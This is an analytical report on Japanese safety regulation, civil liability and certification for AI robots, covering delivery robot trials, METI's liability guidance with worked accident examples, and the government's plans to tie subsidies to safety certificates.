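| Situation | Points to check |
|---|---|
| Traffic cones block the path | A1, A3, I1, I2 |
| A person blocks the path | A1, A3, I1, I2 |
| Several people are in the way, but there is just enough room to pass | All six |
| Someone walks slowly ahead and takes up the path, so the safety margin shrinks unnoticed | All six |
| A person and the robot meet at a blind corner | A2, A3, I1, I3 |
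| The route is closed and the robot has to make a wide detour | All six |

Nakabo's slides give a result only for the cones. The hacobie robot steered around a cone by itself, while Hakobo stopped and alerted its operator, who drove it around the cone. Nakabo reported no particular difference between the two and nothing that seemed odd about either.

This result shows that two different divisions of work can produce the same outcome. The robots would probably fail in different ways. If hacobie chose a bad path, it might hit someone before its operator noticed. Hakobo would probably stay where it was if its connection failed or its operator was busy. Hakobo's approach seems safer for one robot at a cone, but with ten robots it would produce many more calls for help.

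The trial is far too small to show which approach is safer overall. Nakabo doesn't report the number of runs, the operators' response times or any missed alerts. A cone is also an easy obstacle because it is brightly coloured and stays still. Testing the slow walker and the blind corner would be much more informative, especially about whether alerts come early enough to act on. Like the nine points in J-AISI's guide, the six have no pass marks.

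J-AISI plans to look for risks in the long-term operation of delivery robots on public roads. That could reveal problems that a staged trial can't, such as operators becoming bored after weeks without an incident. A test with one operator and ten robots, some of which fail without sending an alert, would address the staffing question more directly.

### Faster and larger robots

Companies also want robots that are faster or carry more. In February 2025, a government working group estimated that larger and faster robots could carry about 9% of the parcels that would otherwise go undelivered because of labour shortages. Present law does not treat these robots as pedestrians.

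The rules change sharply when a delivery robot exceeds the 6 km/h limit. In March 2026 Rakuten ran one at up to 8 km/h, which made it an ordinary car under the Road Traffic Act and a light motor vehicle under the law on vehicle standards. The robot was too small for a normal brake tester, so Rakuten compared measured stopping distances with calculated ones. The company also added reflective tape, tested whether the wheels could catch a person, and ran the robot only in daylight because it was exempt from the headlight rules. Rakuten delivered to six people over two days, cut the average delivery time by about 15% and reported no safety problems.

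Panasonic drove a robot at up to 9 km/h on open roads in Fujisawa, near Tokyo, and at a lower speed on pavements. Safety staff stood along the route with wireless stop buttons, which they never had to use. Delivery times fell by about half. Some residents said they couldn't tell whether the robot would turn, stop or continue.

Toyota tested a small robot and a larger one on a road closed to other traffic in rural Okayama. The larger robot pulled a trailer with a load limit of 200 kg. Its safety scanner gave false detections where the slope changed suddenly, so even a conventional safety sensor can work badly in conditions its designers didn't expect.

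These trials show that the robots can work with staff nearby, but the trials are too short to establish an accident rate. Panasonic hopes to reach 20 km/h. At that speed, a robot has 11 times as much kinetic energy as at 6 km/h. It also travels 2.8 metres during a half-second communication delay, instead of 0.8, so a remote operator would be even less able to prevent a collision.

PwC Consulting's study for METI proposed basing the rules for small, faster robots on those for mopeds or electric scooters, and the rules for larger ones on those for minicars. In PwC's survey of 874 people, only about 30% felt reassured by computer-generated videos of the robots, compared with about half of those who already knew of delivery robots. PwC concluded that more trials would increase acceptance. That is plausible, but people who follow new technology may simply be more comfortable with it.

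PwC also interviewed organisations for people with disabilities. Blind people need a standard warning sound at least ten decibels louder than the surroundings, while deaf people need flashing lights and a display that shows whether the robot is moving.

In March 2026 the cabinet approved a logistics policy that calls for more trials, safety checks and work on traffic rules for these robots. It did not change the speed limit. The city of Uda in Nara Prefecture hopes to test a larger robot on public roads in the 2028 financial year.

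### Robots that handle objects

The delivery robot rules work because these machines only drive, turn and stop. If something goes wrong, stopping is usually safe, though not in the middle of a crossing. The limits on size and speed also keep most collisions fairly mild.

These speed and size limits would do less to make a robot arm safe, since a slow, small arm can still hold a knife. Cutting the power immediately, as the road rules require, might make some grippers drop what they are holding.

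Warehouse arms are also harder to control remotely than delivery robots. An operator can often tell from a camera picture whether a pavement is clear, but a picture may not show how firmly a gripper is squeezing a glass jar. The operator also has much less time. Ten arms that each pick an item every six seconds make 100 picks a minute, so nobody could check each one. An operator could help an arm that has stopped and sent an alert, but would usually see a dangerous pick only after it had happened.

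Other parts of the system could be copied. A law could define a narrow class of robot, such as arms that handle only sealed packages below a certain weight, and an independent body could assess the robot and its remote controls together. The authorities would know whom to contact, and the maker would have to justify the number of robots per operator. The law would also need to limit what the robot may pick up, a restriction that the road rules have not needed.

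Such a system would still affect the developer of a robot foundation model only indirectly. The delivery robot rules place duties on the company that uses the robot and on its remote operator, and the assessment is something robot makers and integrators apply for.

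## Who is liable when an AI robot causes harm

Japan has no special liability law for AI, so someone hurt in an accident with an AI robot can claim damages by proving either that a company was negligent or that the robot was defective. A negligence claim under the Civil Code can be brought against any company involved, including the developer of a robot foundation model. A defect claim under the Product Liability Act doesn't require negligence, but the Act covers only physical goods, so a developer that supplies only software usually isn't liable under it.

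In April 2026, METI published guidance on how courts might apply these laws to AI. It discusses accidents with a mobile warehouse robot, but leaves out cases in which three separate companies develop, provide and use the AI. Many general-purpose robots will probably reach customers this way.

### Negligence and defective products

Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, the injured person has to prove that a company could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it, and that this failure caused the injury. The care a judge expects depends on the size of the risk, the seriousness of the possible harm, and how a reasonable person in the same occupation would behave. If several negligent companies jointly cause an injury, each is liable for the full amount, so the injured person can collect from whichever can pay.

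The Product Liability Act of 1994 makes a company liable for harm from a defective product that it manufactured, processed or imported, even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should normally have. Companies can also claim compensation under the Act. Unlike the European Union's old product liability directive, it covers damage to business property, according to expert slides published by the Cabinet Office (2025).

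The product has to be a movable, which roughly means a physical object other than land or a building. Software alone doesn't qualify, but software built into a robot counts as part of the robot. If a VLA swings a robot arm into a worker, the arm's manufacturer may be liable for a defective arm. If the arm came from abroad, the worker can also claim against the importer. If a foreign developer sends a model over the internet, no movable is imported, so the worker would have to prove that the developer was negligent.

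Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) considers that the Product Liability Act can apply even if the AI runs on a separate server, as long as the manufacturer supplies it as an integrated part of the robot. A robot maker therefore probably can't avoid product liability by moving the vision-language-action (VLA) model to the cloud. A developer that sells its model inside a physical control unit might also be liable as the manufacturer of a component.

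As of June 2026, the government had not decided to reform the Act. The Act's only amendment so far concerned time limits for claims, according to a Cabinet Office (2025) overview. The European Union's new directive, by contrast, treats software as a product and applies to goods put on the market from 9 December 2026.

At a hearing of the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会, 2026) on 22 June, an official from the Consumer Affairs Agency said the agency was still studying foreign law. It had commissioned a survey of EU law the year before and planned one of US law. It also wanted to see how the new European rules worked in court. A commission member, Osawa, urged the agency to act soon, before Japanese law fell far behind. The chair, Kano, doubted that spending the five years of the current consumer plan on research was enough.

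The Consumer Commission returned to the subject a week later. Ando, a product liability consultant at SOMPO Risk Management, said that software was becoming the core technology in many products and that revising the Act was worth discussing. The Act has a defence that protects a manufacturer if nobody could have recognised the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at delivery. The deputy chair, Kuroki, asked which date should count for physical AI, since its software keeps changing after delivery. Ando had no firm answer, but thought Japan should follow the EU, where manufacturers' liability extends to updates.

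### How METI divides AI into two types

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) interprets existing law. It is not law itself, and METI warns that judges may disagree with it. METI wrote it because there were few precedents on AI accidents, and businesses gave the resulting uncertainty as a reason for not developing or adopting AI. A study group of legal and technical experts, chaired by Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University, discussed the text, and METI took public comments for about a month before publishing version 1.0 on 9 April.

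METI distinguishes AI that supports a human decision from AI that people rely on in place of one. It calls them "assistive/supportive" and "dependable/substitutive" AI, shortened here to supportive and substitutive. A supportive system leaves the final judgement to a person, and METI thinks most current AI is of this type. To count as substitutive, a system must be offered as a replacement for human judgement and meet two conditions:

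- **Necessity:** Leaving the decision to the AI brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person involved, such as handling far more work than the staff could.
- **Accuracy and safety:** The AI works at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same job. If it is weaker in some situations, the company can make up for this with human checks or other equipment.

Some AI can't be substitutive, for example when a law requires a person to make the decision. METI would also accept efficiency as a reason to rely on an AI in some cases, but not where the AI could seriously harm someone's life or health.

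The idea comes from two Supreme Court cases about people who withdrew money from other people's accounts at cash machines. Because no clerk had approved the withdrawals, the court considered in 2003 whether the bank had taken enough care in setting up and managing the whole system, rather than whether a clerk had been careless. METI proposes the same test for companies that use substitutive AI.

| Company | If the AI supports a human decision | If the AI replaces a human decision |
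|---|---|---|
| User | Make the final decision with the care the job normally requires, whether or not the AI agrees | Build a suitable process around the AI and keep its risks low during use, without having to catch every wrong output |
| Provider and developer | Explain the AI's limits, proper use and main risks; add safeguards where the user can't easily foresee or control a risk | Meet a higher standard of design, with safeguards against wrong outputs and any updates needed for safety; explain when people should step in |

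METI illustrates supportive AI with a route planner that sends a delivery driver down a road too narrow for the vehicle. The driver hesitates but goes ahead because the schedule is tight. METI thinks the driver was probably negligent, which would make the delivery company liable as the employer. The software company would probably not be liable, because it had told its customer that drivers must check the road.

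The AI Guidelines for Business recommend that a person approve an AI robot's riskier actions. This safeguard could shift liability from the company that designed the robot to the one that employs the person approving its actions. If a warehouse worker has to approve each heavy lift, a court following the reasoning above might treat the robot's AI as supportive and focus on the worker's decision, even if the worker had two seconds to make it.

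### The blade in the bag

In METI's visual inspection example, a bag manufacturer pays an inspection company to look for metal fragments in its bags. The inspection company uses X-ray equipment with image recognition AI from a separate developer. It has adjusted the AI to find about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or more under specific conditions, and its staff check any image for which the AI's result is uncertain. The combined process is more accurate than human inspection and takes about half the time.

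The AI operates for three years without a serious problem. In the fourth year, it misses a 2 cm box cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer. Although such a miss was extremely unlikely, the contract between the manufacturer and the inspection company doesn't specify a detection rate. It requires only "commercially reasonable care and skill".

The bag manufacturer is liable under the Product Liability Act because it sold a bag with a blade in it. The customer doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

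The inspection company provided a service, so its liability depends on whether it was negligent. METI considers the AI very likely to be substitutive, because it speeds up the work and is more accurate than people. For comparison, the ministry cites a 2014 Tokyo District Court judgment on X-ray inspection of bags. The court expected the inspector to find most of the objects that a person of average attentiveness would normally find, but not every object.

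The company should therefore have chosen sensibly which images people review, used experienced reviewers, checked whether the AI was getting worse, and learned from its mistakes. If it did, it is probably not liable for this one miss. The AI developer is also unlikely to be liable to the customer if its system was as accurate as a reasonable inspector and met its contract terms.

The customer gets compensation in this example because a physical product caused the injury. Someone harmed only by a service might get nothing if everyone had been careful. Even if a company chose its AI carelessly, it can be hard to show that the choice caused an injury. Suppose the inspection company should have used a system that finds 90% of objects but used one that finds 70%. The better system might have found the blade, but nobody can be sure. METI suggests that judges combine such statistics with other evidence.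 It is wary of awarding a share of the damages in proportion to probability, as some courts did in mercury poisoning cases.

### The warehouse robot that hit a worker

METI's other physical example is a cart-type robot that weighs 300 kg, carries up to 500 kg and moves at up to 1.2 metres per second. After a risk assessment, a logistics company uses several of them alongside its warehouse staff. METI thinks the navigation system could count as substitutive, because it allows work at night and could be at least as safe as a forklift with a driver. METI then considers several accidents.

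| Accident | The manufacturer | The warehouse operator |
|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the software underestimate the stopping distance, and the robot hits a worker | Probably liable for a design defect | Probably not liable, because it could hardly have prepared for this |
| The operator neglects to clean the sensors, and the robot brakes too late | Probably not liable if it explained the maintenance and the robot could warn of poor sensor performance | May have breached its duty to protect employees |
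| The AI doesn't recognise a worker carrying a stepladder sideways, who then steps suddenly into the robot's path | Probably not liable, because it had explained the AI's limits and the separate stop function worked | May have breached its duty, for example by not stopping the robots while staff dealt with a problem |
| An update after delivery introduces the stopping-distance bug | Liable if negligent; the experts disagreed about product liability | Not discussed separately |
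| A language model advises a worker to switch off a battery safeguard, and a fire destroys the operator's goods | Probably liable if workers were meant to rely on the advice, and possibly liable in any case for letting them switch off the safeguard | May receive less compensation because of its own negligence |

To decide whether an AI robot used in a warehouse is defective, a judge could compare its accident rate with the rate before the warehouse introduced it, or ask whether a human forklift driver would have avoided the accident. METI thinks neither comparison is enough, because data are scarce and the machines differ. It gives more weight to whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. The judge should consider the site and its risk assessment, and shouldn't expect a design that costs far more than the parties agreed on.

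In the stepladder case, METI is lenient towards the image recognition partly because a separate, conventional safety function could still stop the robot. A court might expect more of a VLA that controls a robot's grip, because there may be nothing to catch the load if the robot drops it.

### An illustration: a dropped crate after an update

This accident is hypothetical and is not one of METI's examples. A warehouse uses a general-purpose, two-armed robot controlled by a VLA. The model's developer releases an update that makes the robot faster. The robot maker approves it, and the system integrator installs it. Two weeks later, during a public tour, the robot lifts a 12 kg crate towards a shelf, changes its grip halfway and drops the crate, which breaks a visitor's foot. The safety scanner was working, but the visitor was standing outside the area where it would have stopped the robot.

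The visitor has to prove the case against each company, though each will need evidence of its own to answer the claim.

**The model developer** supplied only software, so the visitor would have to show negligence, mainly that the developer could have foreseen that the faster model would handle heavy loads worse and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent this. The developer would want to show that it compared the old and new versions on heavy crates before the release, and told the robot maker what had changed and which loads it hadn't tested. If the developer is a foreign company, Japanese courts can normally hear the case because the injury happened in Japan, and Japanese law would normally apply, but the visitor might still have to enforce the judgment abroad.

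**The robot maker** is the obvious target for a product liability claim, but judges normally assess defects as of the date of delivery, when the robot still had the old model. METI's study group was divided on whether a later update counts. On the narrow view, it matters only if the robot had a flaw at delivery that made an update necessary. On the broader view, a robot sold with the expectation of updates should be judged with those updates included, because the maker in effect delivers its control system again each time. That argument is weaker if the model developer sends the update to the warehouse without involving the robot maker.

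The visitor could try to avoid the dispute by arguing that the robot was badly designed from the start. For example, a gripper that locks mechanically under load might have held the crate whatever command the model sent. The maker would then have to explain why such a gripper was impractical or too expensive. Because the visitor can also claim negligence, the maker would want to show what it tested before approving the update.

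**The integrator** doesn't appear in METI's examples. A court might treat it as a manufacturer if it combined arms, grippers and safety equipment into what was effectively a new product, but it's less clear that installing a new model would count as manufacturing. In a negligence claim, the integrator would want to show that it tested the update with the warehouse's crates, or that its contract left this testing to someone else and it warned the operator that the update still needed testing.

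**The warehouse operator** can rely on the robot's judgement only if the robot handles crates at least as safely as a reasonable worker. Two years of good results with the old model wouldn't prove this for the new one. The operator would want to show that it checked the robot after the update, assessed the risk of public tours, and kept visitors away from lifted loads. METI assumes people near its warehouse robot have been trained. It notes that robots in more open places may need a more general level of safety because children and elderly people may be near them.

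If several of the companies were negligent, the visitor could claim the full amount from any of them. A judge could reduce the damages if the visitor had been careless too, for example by ducking under a barrier.

### Evidence and logs

The visitor probably won't know why the robot changed its grip, and the companies will have most of the evidence. Japanese courts sometimes make product liability claims easier by presuming a defect if the product was in ordinary use and something abnormal happened that caused the injury. METI thinks courts could do the same for autonomous robots. A sudden dangerous movement for no good reason would easily count as abnormal, but it's harder to say what is abnormal for a robot that behaves differently in every situation. The presumption also wouldn't settle whether the defect had to exist at delivery.

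The visitor can also ask the court to order a company to produce documents. If the company objects that they contain trade secrets, the judge weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. If a company being sued disobeys the order, the judge may accept what the visitor says about the documents, but a company outside the lawsuit risks only a fine. This gives the visitor a reason to sue the model developer as well as the robot maker, even if only to get the developer's test results.

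METI advises the inspection company in its example to keep its X-ray images, the AI's judgements and the results of human reviews. J-AISI's robotics guide contains similar checks for robots. For the dropped crate, readings of the gripper's force would also be useful. Such records could help the visitor prove the case, but without them even a careful company would find it hard to show that it had taken care.

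Even strong claims can be too expensive to pursue. Ito, a lawyer who represents consumers, told the Consumer Commission about a person who was burned by a mobile phone. The case took eight and a half years and ended in an award of about 2.2 million yen. The award included 1.7 million yen for investigation and legal costs but didn't cover all of them. The court had presumed a defect, but Ito said that another judge refused to do so in one of Ito's own cases in 2021. He also said that most people who consult him give up before going to court. Investigating a VLA would probably cost more than investigating a phone.

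### Contracts and insurance

The companies can agree on who bears a loss, but their contracts don't remove the visitor's right to claim. One member of METI's study group, discussing the route planner, said that AI suppliers usually limit their liability to intentional harm and gross negligence. If the VLA's developer had such a clause, a warehouse operator that paid the visitor might recover nothing from the developer for an ordinary mistake in the update. An operator with enough bargaining power could ask for advance notice of updates, the right to refuse them and compensation if they cause an accident.

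A contract's wording can also affect whether the supplier has to pay. Ando described a contract that made a supplier pay for any "defect" in an industrial product. The product didn't work and the customer had to replace every unit, but he advised that the supplier arguably owed nothing, because the Product Liability Act uses "defect" only for a lack of safety. A warehouse that wants compensation if a robot keeps stopping should have that written into the contract.

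METI mentions insurance only in footnotes. Workers' accident compensation insurance pays some of an injured employee's losses, such as medical costs, but it would not cover a member of the public touring the warehouse. A company with liability insurance could pass much of the cost of the visitor's claim to its insurer, which might then try to recover the money from another company. METI also notes that premiums are closely related to accident rates. Insurers have little accident data on general-purpose robots, and each major update makes the existing data less useful.

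### Voluntary guidelines as a standard of care

Whether a company followed the AI Guidelines for Business does not by itself determine whether it was negligent, but METI thinks that following them can help its defence. If the company analysed the risks properly and an unusual, hard-to-foresee accident still happened, a judge could take this as a sign that it was not negligent. Reasonable precautions against known risks would also count in its favour, and so could checking whether a supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

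The guidelines are less useful in product liability claims, because a careful manufacturer can still sell a defective robot. Detailed technical standards may matter more. In 2007, one court held that a child seat meeting the Japanese standard could normally be presumed to restrain a child safely. Another court held that year that failing to meet a Japanese standard did not by itself make a product defective.

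METI had hoped to make the guidelines more effective by connecting them to liability. In its slides for the study group's first meeting, in August 2025, METI warned that companies might not follow them otherwise. But METI wrote that version 1.2 did not discuss products with built-in AI in detail, so a robot maker can cite few specific precautions from it.

### Objections from legal experts

Objections in the study group shaped several features of the guidance, including its name. METI first planned to call it a *junsoku*, which suggests a set of rules. According to METI's October 2025 slides, members thought this too strong because the courts have the final say on what the law means. METI agreed to reconsider and eventually called the document a *tebiki*, or handbook.

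Members also warned that businesses would have little reason to use AI if they were responsible for every decision made with it. They suggested that a company might be allowed to trust the judgement of a highly capable system. METI responded by presenting an image recognition example at the next meeting, and the final guidance allows such trust for substitutive AI. METI's January 2026 slides also record the opposing view that a user shouldn't escape liability merely because nobody can see how the AI reached its decision. METI promised to take this into account.

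The study group left other problems unresolved. Its members thought the law might need a new way to deal with the technical complexity of autonomous machines, because it can be very hard to show that a machine behaved abnormally. They also worried that companies would rather settle than disclose how their AI failed, so other developers would learn nothing from the accident. They suggested that regulators might need to collect safety information outside the courts, but METI's guidance doesn't create a system for this.

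## Safety certification and public money in the AI Robotics Strategy

The Japanese government plans to have AI robots certified as safe and to make its subsidies depend on the certificates. This is part of the liaison conference's AI Robotics Strategy of March 2026, amended in May. The plan could give robot makers a financial reason to prove that their machines are safe, even where no law requires it. Most of the scheme doesn't exist yet, and by early December 2026 the government had apparently not announced who would issue the certificates, what tests a robot would have to pass, or when the scheme would start.

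### Ten million robots by 2040

The liaison conference expects the world market for multi-purpose robots to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040. It wants Japan to take more than 30% of that market, a share worth 20 trillion yen, and to rank alongside the United States and China. It also wants about ten million AI robots at work in Japan by then. The March overview included the market target but not the target of ten million robots, which the ministries added in May.

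The ministries chose 18 fields for these robots and set targets for the number of robots in several of them. The table uses figures from the conference's roadmap.

| Field | Target for 2030 | Target for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing of many products in small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million |
| Warehouses and delivery | 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1.53 million |
| Nursing care | None given | 700,000 |
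| Civil engineering and building (two fields) | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |

The 2040 figures in the table add up to 6.85 million. The other 11 fields are shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, restaurants and food manufacturing, medicine, farming, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, police work and defence. The ministries calculated the targets assuming that all the necessary policy support would be available, so the figures are closer to ambitions than forecasts.

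In the fields with targets for both years, more than nine in ten of the planned robots would arrive after 2030. A safety certification scheme that took until 2029 to build could therefore still cover most of them, although makers would have settled many of their designs by then.

Until about 2030, the ministries want to concentrate on eight tasks that many fields share:

- inspection indoors;
- inspection outdoors or in partly open places;
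- transport indoors;
- transport outdoors or in partly open places;
- cleaning;
- receiving and shipping goods, including stacking pallets;
- handling objects;
- welding, painting and machining.

Most of these tasks involve patrolling or moving things, and many can still be done by a slow or slightly clumsy robot. Work that needs skilled fingers, such as assembling small parts, is meant to follow later. This order also makes sense for safety, since a slow robot has more time to stop. But the early tasks include serving meals in care homes, where a gentle bump could break a resident's hip.

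The ministries say the robot plans of 2015 and 2019 had limited results because Japan had too few system integrators able to handle a difficult job from design to maintenance, and because companies shared too few standards, parts and lessons. They also say demand stayed small because makers wouldn't invest in mass production without orders and customers wouldn't order while prices were high. The government now wants to support makers and buyers at the same time.

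This list of causes doesn't include a lack of trust in the robots' safety. That weakens the argument that certification is the key to wider use, though robots that work among people may still need it. The conference's summary does name safety arguments and certification among the problems that several fields now share.

### How the safety scheme would work

The ministries first want to develop technical requirements for safety, security, privacy and working alongside people. A certification scheme, backed by advanced testing facilities, would then check robots against such requirements. Finally, the ministries would link support for buyers to the requirements, for example by subsidising only robots certified under the scheme.

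Suppose a warehouse operator wants a robot arm that costs ten million yen and hopes for a subsidy of half the price. If the subsidy required a safety certificate, an uncertified arm would have to be five million yen cheaper to compete. The operator would ask its integrator for a certified arm, and the integrator would ask the robot maker for test results. The maker might then need evidence from the developer of the vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls the arm. The subsidy could therefore influence a foreign developer whom Japanese inspectors have no power to inspect.

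The government's commitment to certification varies between documents. In the summary, the ministries promise only to consider setting up certification. In the full text, they combine setting it up with a review of safety regulation, and cite a certification requirement as one way to link the scheme to subsidies. They are firmest in the policy package that accompanied the May amendment, where they commit to establishing the scheme and linking each support measure to it. The minutes of the May meeting don't explain the difference, as they record no discussion of certification.

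| Part of the scheme | Situation in late 2026 | Who is to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | J-AISI has published a first guide without pass marks; research continues | J-AISI and AIST, with the industry bodies JARA and RRI |
| Test methods and data | In development, with first results due by March 2027 | AIST, with universities and companies |
| Test sites | Some exist, such as the Fukushima Robot Test Field; the ministries have promised a large new centre | Government, companies and researchers; no operator named |
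| Certification | Promised | No operator named |
| Review of safety regulation | Under way | MHLW for workplaces, other ministries for matters such as fire and roads |
| Shared safety arguments | Promised | Robot makers, parts makers and integrators, with public support |
| Subsidy conditions | Promised in principle | The ministries that provide the support |

J-AISI could become a certifier. In a diagram in his May slides, Nakabo placed the institute between the companies that supply robots and the public that uses them, with responsibility for guidelines and certification. This may be only a proposal, and J-AISI currently says it does not guarantee that any robot is safe.

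The most definite work on testing is in a January 2026 project plan, in which METI asked AIST to build benchmark data for conformity assessment (checking a product against a stated standard). AIST is to test its evaluation scenarios by March 2027 on four AI products or services, two that help with daily life and two involving robots that work beside people. METI also listed a group on conformity assessment within J-AISI. A trial on four products is enough to find faults in a test method, but it covers far too few to show that the method works for 18 fields.

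The promised centre would have copies of factories, warehouses and disaster sites, and computers for simulation. It would collect data, train models, evaluate safety and help write standards. A maker could test there whether a robot arm drops wet boxes before using it near workers. However, the centre would need to keep some tests secret from developers, or a model could learn to do well in its copy of a warehouse but not in real ones.

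### Safety arguments that companies can share

A safety argument is a structured explanation of why a machine is safe enough for a particular use. It connects each claim to evidence and states the conditions under which it holds. For the warehouse arm, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure a packer. A supporting claim could be that a scanner stops the arm in time, with measured stopping distances as evidence. Another could be that the arm never lifts more than two kilograms, because its controller blocks heavier lifts.

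The ministries want companies to standardise these arguments along with robot parts, connections and data formats. A gripper maker could then supply an argument that its gripper holds a box during a power cut, and every integrator could reuse that argument. This would save small integrators a lot of work.

Reuse is risky when parts affect each other. A gripper that holds dry cardboard safely may drop boxes if a new VLA lifts them by one corner. The integrator would have to check that the gripper maker's conditions still apply, and a certifier would have to check the combination. A shared format also can't establish which tasks a robot can do safely, the question the physical AI group raised at AIST's workshop.

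### Which rules are under review

The roadmap calls for clearer safety rules for work with AI robots in field after field, including rules on when a robot needs a fence. The ministries refer the issue to MHLW's expert panel on unmanned machines.

Other rules concern dangers that have little to do with the AI model. Warehouse operators may want many robots to charge themselves unattended at night, but lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, so officials plan to work out how this fits with fire regulations. Robots that cross between fire compartments must not stop a fire shutter from closing. Construction companies want to know how a four-legged robot is allowed to walk along a public road between a site and its office.

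For shipbuilding, the roadmap calls for ways to store an AI's decisions and sensor records in case a robot injures someone or damages a ship, and for a clearer division of responsibility among makers, integrators and users. For care, the ministries admit that nobody has properly worked out how AI robots fit into the existing classes of safety standard, and they plan to consider guidelines.

Company representatives on METI's study group asked for both new safety standards and looser rules. At the group's February meeting, a member named Serizawa said that nobody can predict how a robot will move when AI generates its movements for an unfamiliar object. He asked for standards, certification and evaluation methods to reduce the work of risk assessment at each site. Ishida, who spoke for the building industry, asked for looser rules, and said in March that legal procedures and uncertainty about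 robots' legal status were a heavy burden on users.

These requests are compatible if a certificate replaces some paperwork. If a robot's stopping distance were certified, for example, employers could avoid measuring it again in every warehouse. But they would still have to assess each site, because the certifier can't know about local hazards such as a blind corner beside the packing table.

### Where the subsidies reach

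The ministries want to help companies collect data, evaluate robots and develop models during trials. Once a robot is ready for wider use, they want to reduce the risk for large customers that commit to buying regularly. Public bodies would also buy robots for disaster response, construction, defence and research, which would give makers steady orders.

The link to certification is meant to apply to both phases, but the requirements should differ. Trials are often run to gather the evidence needed for a certificate, so they can't require a full certificate at the start. It would be more realistic to require a safety plan, trained staff and accident reporting. If the ministries imposed no conditions until full certification was ready, they could pay for thousands of robots that no independent body had checked.

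Public buyers may influence robot makers more than subsidies do. The ministries intend to let fire services try out AI robots and then to supply the ones that prove effective and safe in the field. A fire service can reject a robot that loses its balance on a wet staircase, and the maker will usually fix the problem to keep the customer.

Many robots will be bought without subsidies, though. METI's staff told the study group in February that the state wouldn't finance every field and that robots should in principle spread without help. A company that pays the full price itself could ignore a certificate that matters only for subsidies. If an uncertified foreign robot costs half as much as a certified one, a company might choose it even when offered a generous subsidy for the certified one.

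The form of the subsidy can also exclude users who need it. Security companies often rent patrol robots by the month, while most public support pays for initial purchases. The ministries are considering changes, without which a certificate tied to purchase subsidies would have little effect on rented robots.

### Care robots and the first ISO 13482 certificates

Japan has tried before to build a market for new robots through safety certification. From financial year 2009 to 2013, NEDO funded a project on robots that help people in daily life. AIST and other partners developed test methods, and a safety test centre opened in Tsukuba in 2010. Engineers there could test, for example, how hard a robot hit a dummy, whether it tipped over on a slope and whether radio interference disturbed its controls.

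The work contributed to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. In 2013 the certification body JQA certified Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit that supports the wearer's legs, against a draft of the standard. ISO published the final version in February 2014, and Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with a section that converts into a wheelchair, received a certificate that month.

The project succeeded technically, since domestic companies were ready when the standard appeared. The government could repeat this with AI robots, and METI's current project follows a similar path from research to guidelines to international standards.

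The commercial results were disappointing. Japan had some of the first certified care robots in the world, yet the ministries now say the country has fallen behind in service robots. The certificates didn't cause this, and the market might have been smaller without them. But the experience suggests that a voluntary certificate can't create demand if a robot is expensive or saves little time. A care home receives publicly fixed fees, so it can't simply charge residents more to pay for a safer robot.

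Certification is also much cheaper per robot in a large market. Suppose an assessment costs 20 million yen. This adds 200,000 yen to the price of each robot if the maker sells 100, but only 2,000 yen if it sells 10,000. If the maker updates the AI model four times a year and each update needs a full assessment, the annual cost rises to 80 million yen.

According to the roadmap, security companies fear that compulsory certification to a Japanese standard for patrol robots in public places would raise the robots' price and require a new certificate for every upgrade. They also object to having to follow both that standard and similar rules for remote-controlled delivery vehicles. The ministries have promised to avoid excessive double regulation.

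Their complaint is reasonable, but exempting all updates would be dangerous. The certifier could repeat only the tests whose results the update might change. For example, a patrol robot with a new voice wouldn't need another braking test, but a warehouse arm with a new VLA would need new tests of grasping and of movement near people, even if its motors and scanner stayed the same.

### The JC-STAR security label

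JC-STAR is a more recent model for certification, and the ministries suggest using or extending it for robot security. IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI's secretariat, launched this voluntary labelling scheme for connected devices in March 2025. At the lower two of its four levels, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it meets the requirements, while the upper two require an independent assessment.

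The basic level deals with common weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords and software that the owner can't update. Many products share these problems, so one short list of requirements can cover cameras, routers and perhaps robots. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, which keeps this level cheap, but buyers have to trust the manufacturer's check.

JC-STAR also relies less on private buyers than the care robot certificates did, because the government planned from the start to use the labels in its own purchasing. A ministry that buys thousands of network cameras can make a label worthwhile for manufacturers, which may then sell the same secure product to other buyers. Orders from fire services and construction authorities could do the same for AI robots.

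A robot safety label with several levels would be harder to design than a cybersecurity label. A weak password is a problem in almost any building, but a safe lifting speed depends on the load and on who is nearby. Each level would have to state a grade and a specific use, such as moving sealed boxes of up to ten kilograms among trained staff. Self-declaration might be enough for a small robot that can't hurt anyone, but it would give families little assurance about a humanoid in a care home.

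A JC-STAR label also wouldn't show that a robot is physically safe. The security measures it certifies could help keep a hacker from taking over the warehouse arm, but they wouldn't prevent an error in the arm's own model from causing a bad grip. Buyers could easily confuse security with physical safety if the government put both under one label.

### What exporters must do abroad

Japanese robot makers that sell in Europe will face binding rules before Japan's voluntary scheme is likely to be ready. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements, prepare technical documents and attach the CE mark. Authorities can order a dangerous machine off the market.

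Manufacturers can do the assessment themselves for most robots. An independent body must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This would apply to a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person and keeps learning how to recognise people. The wording is unclear on whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before delivery. A VLA that only picks goods would usually not need outside assessment if an ordinary scanner protects the workers.

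The EU rules deal with updates more directly than Japan's workplace declarations do. Anyone who changes a machine's hardware or software after its sale takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer hadn't planned the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. An integrator that installed a different VLA in a customer's robot arm might therefore have to assess the arm again. If the manufacturer planned the update, its risk assessment should already have covered it. The machine must also keep a record of new versions of its safety software for five years.

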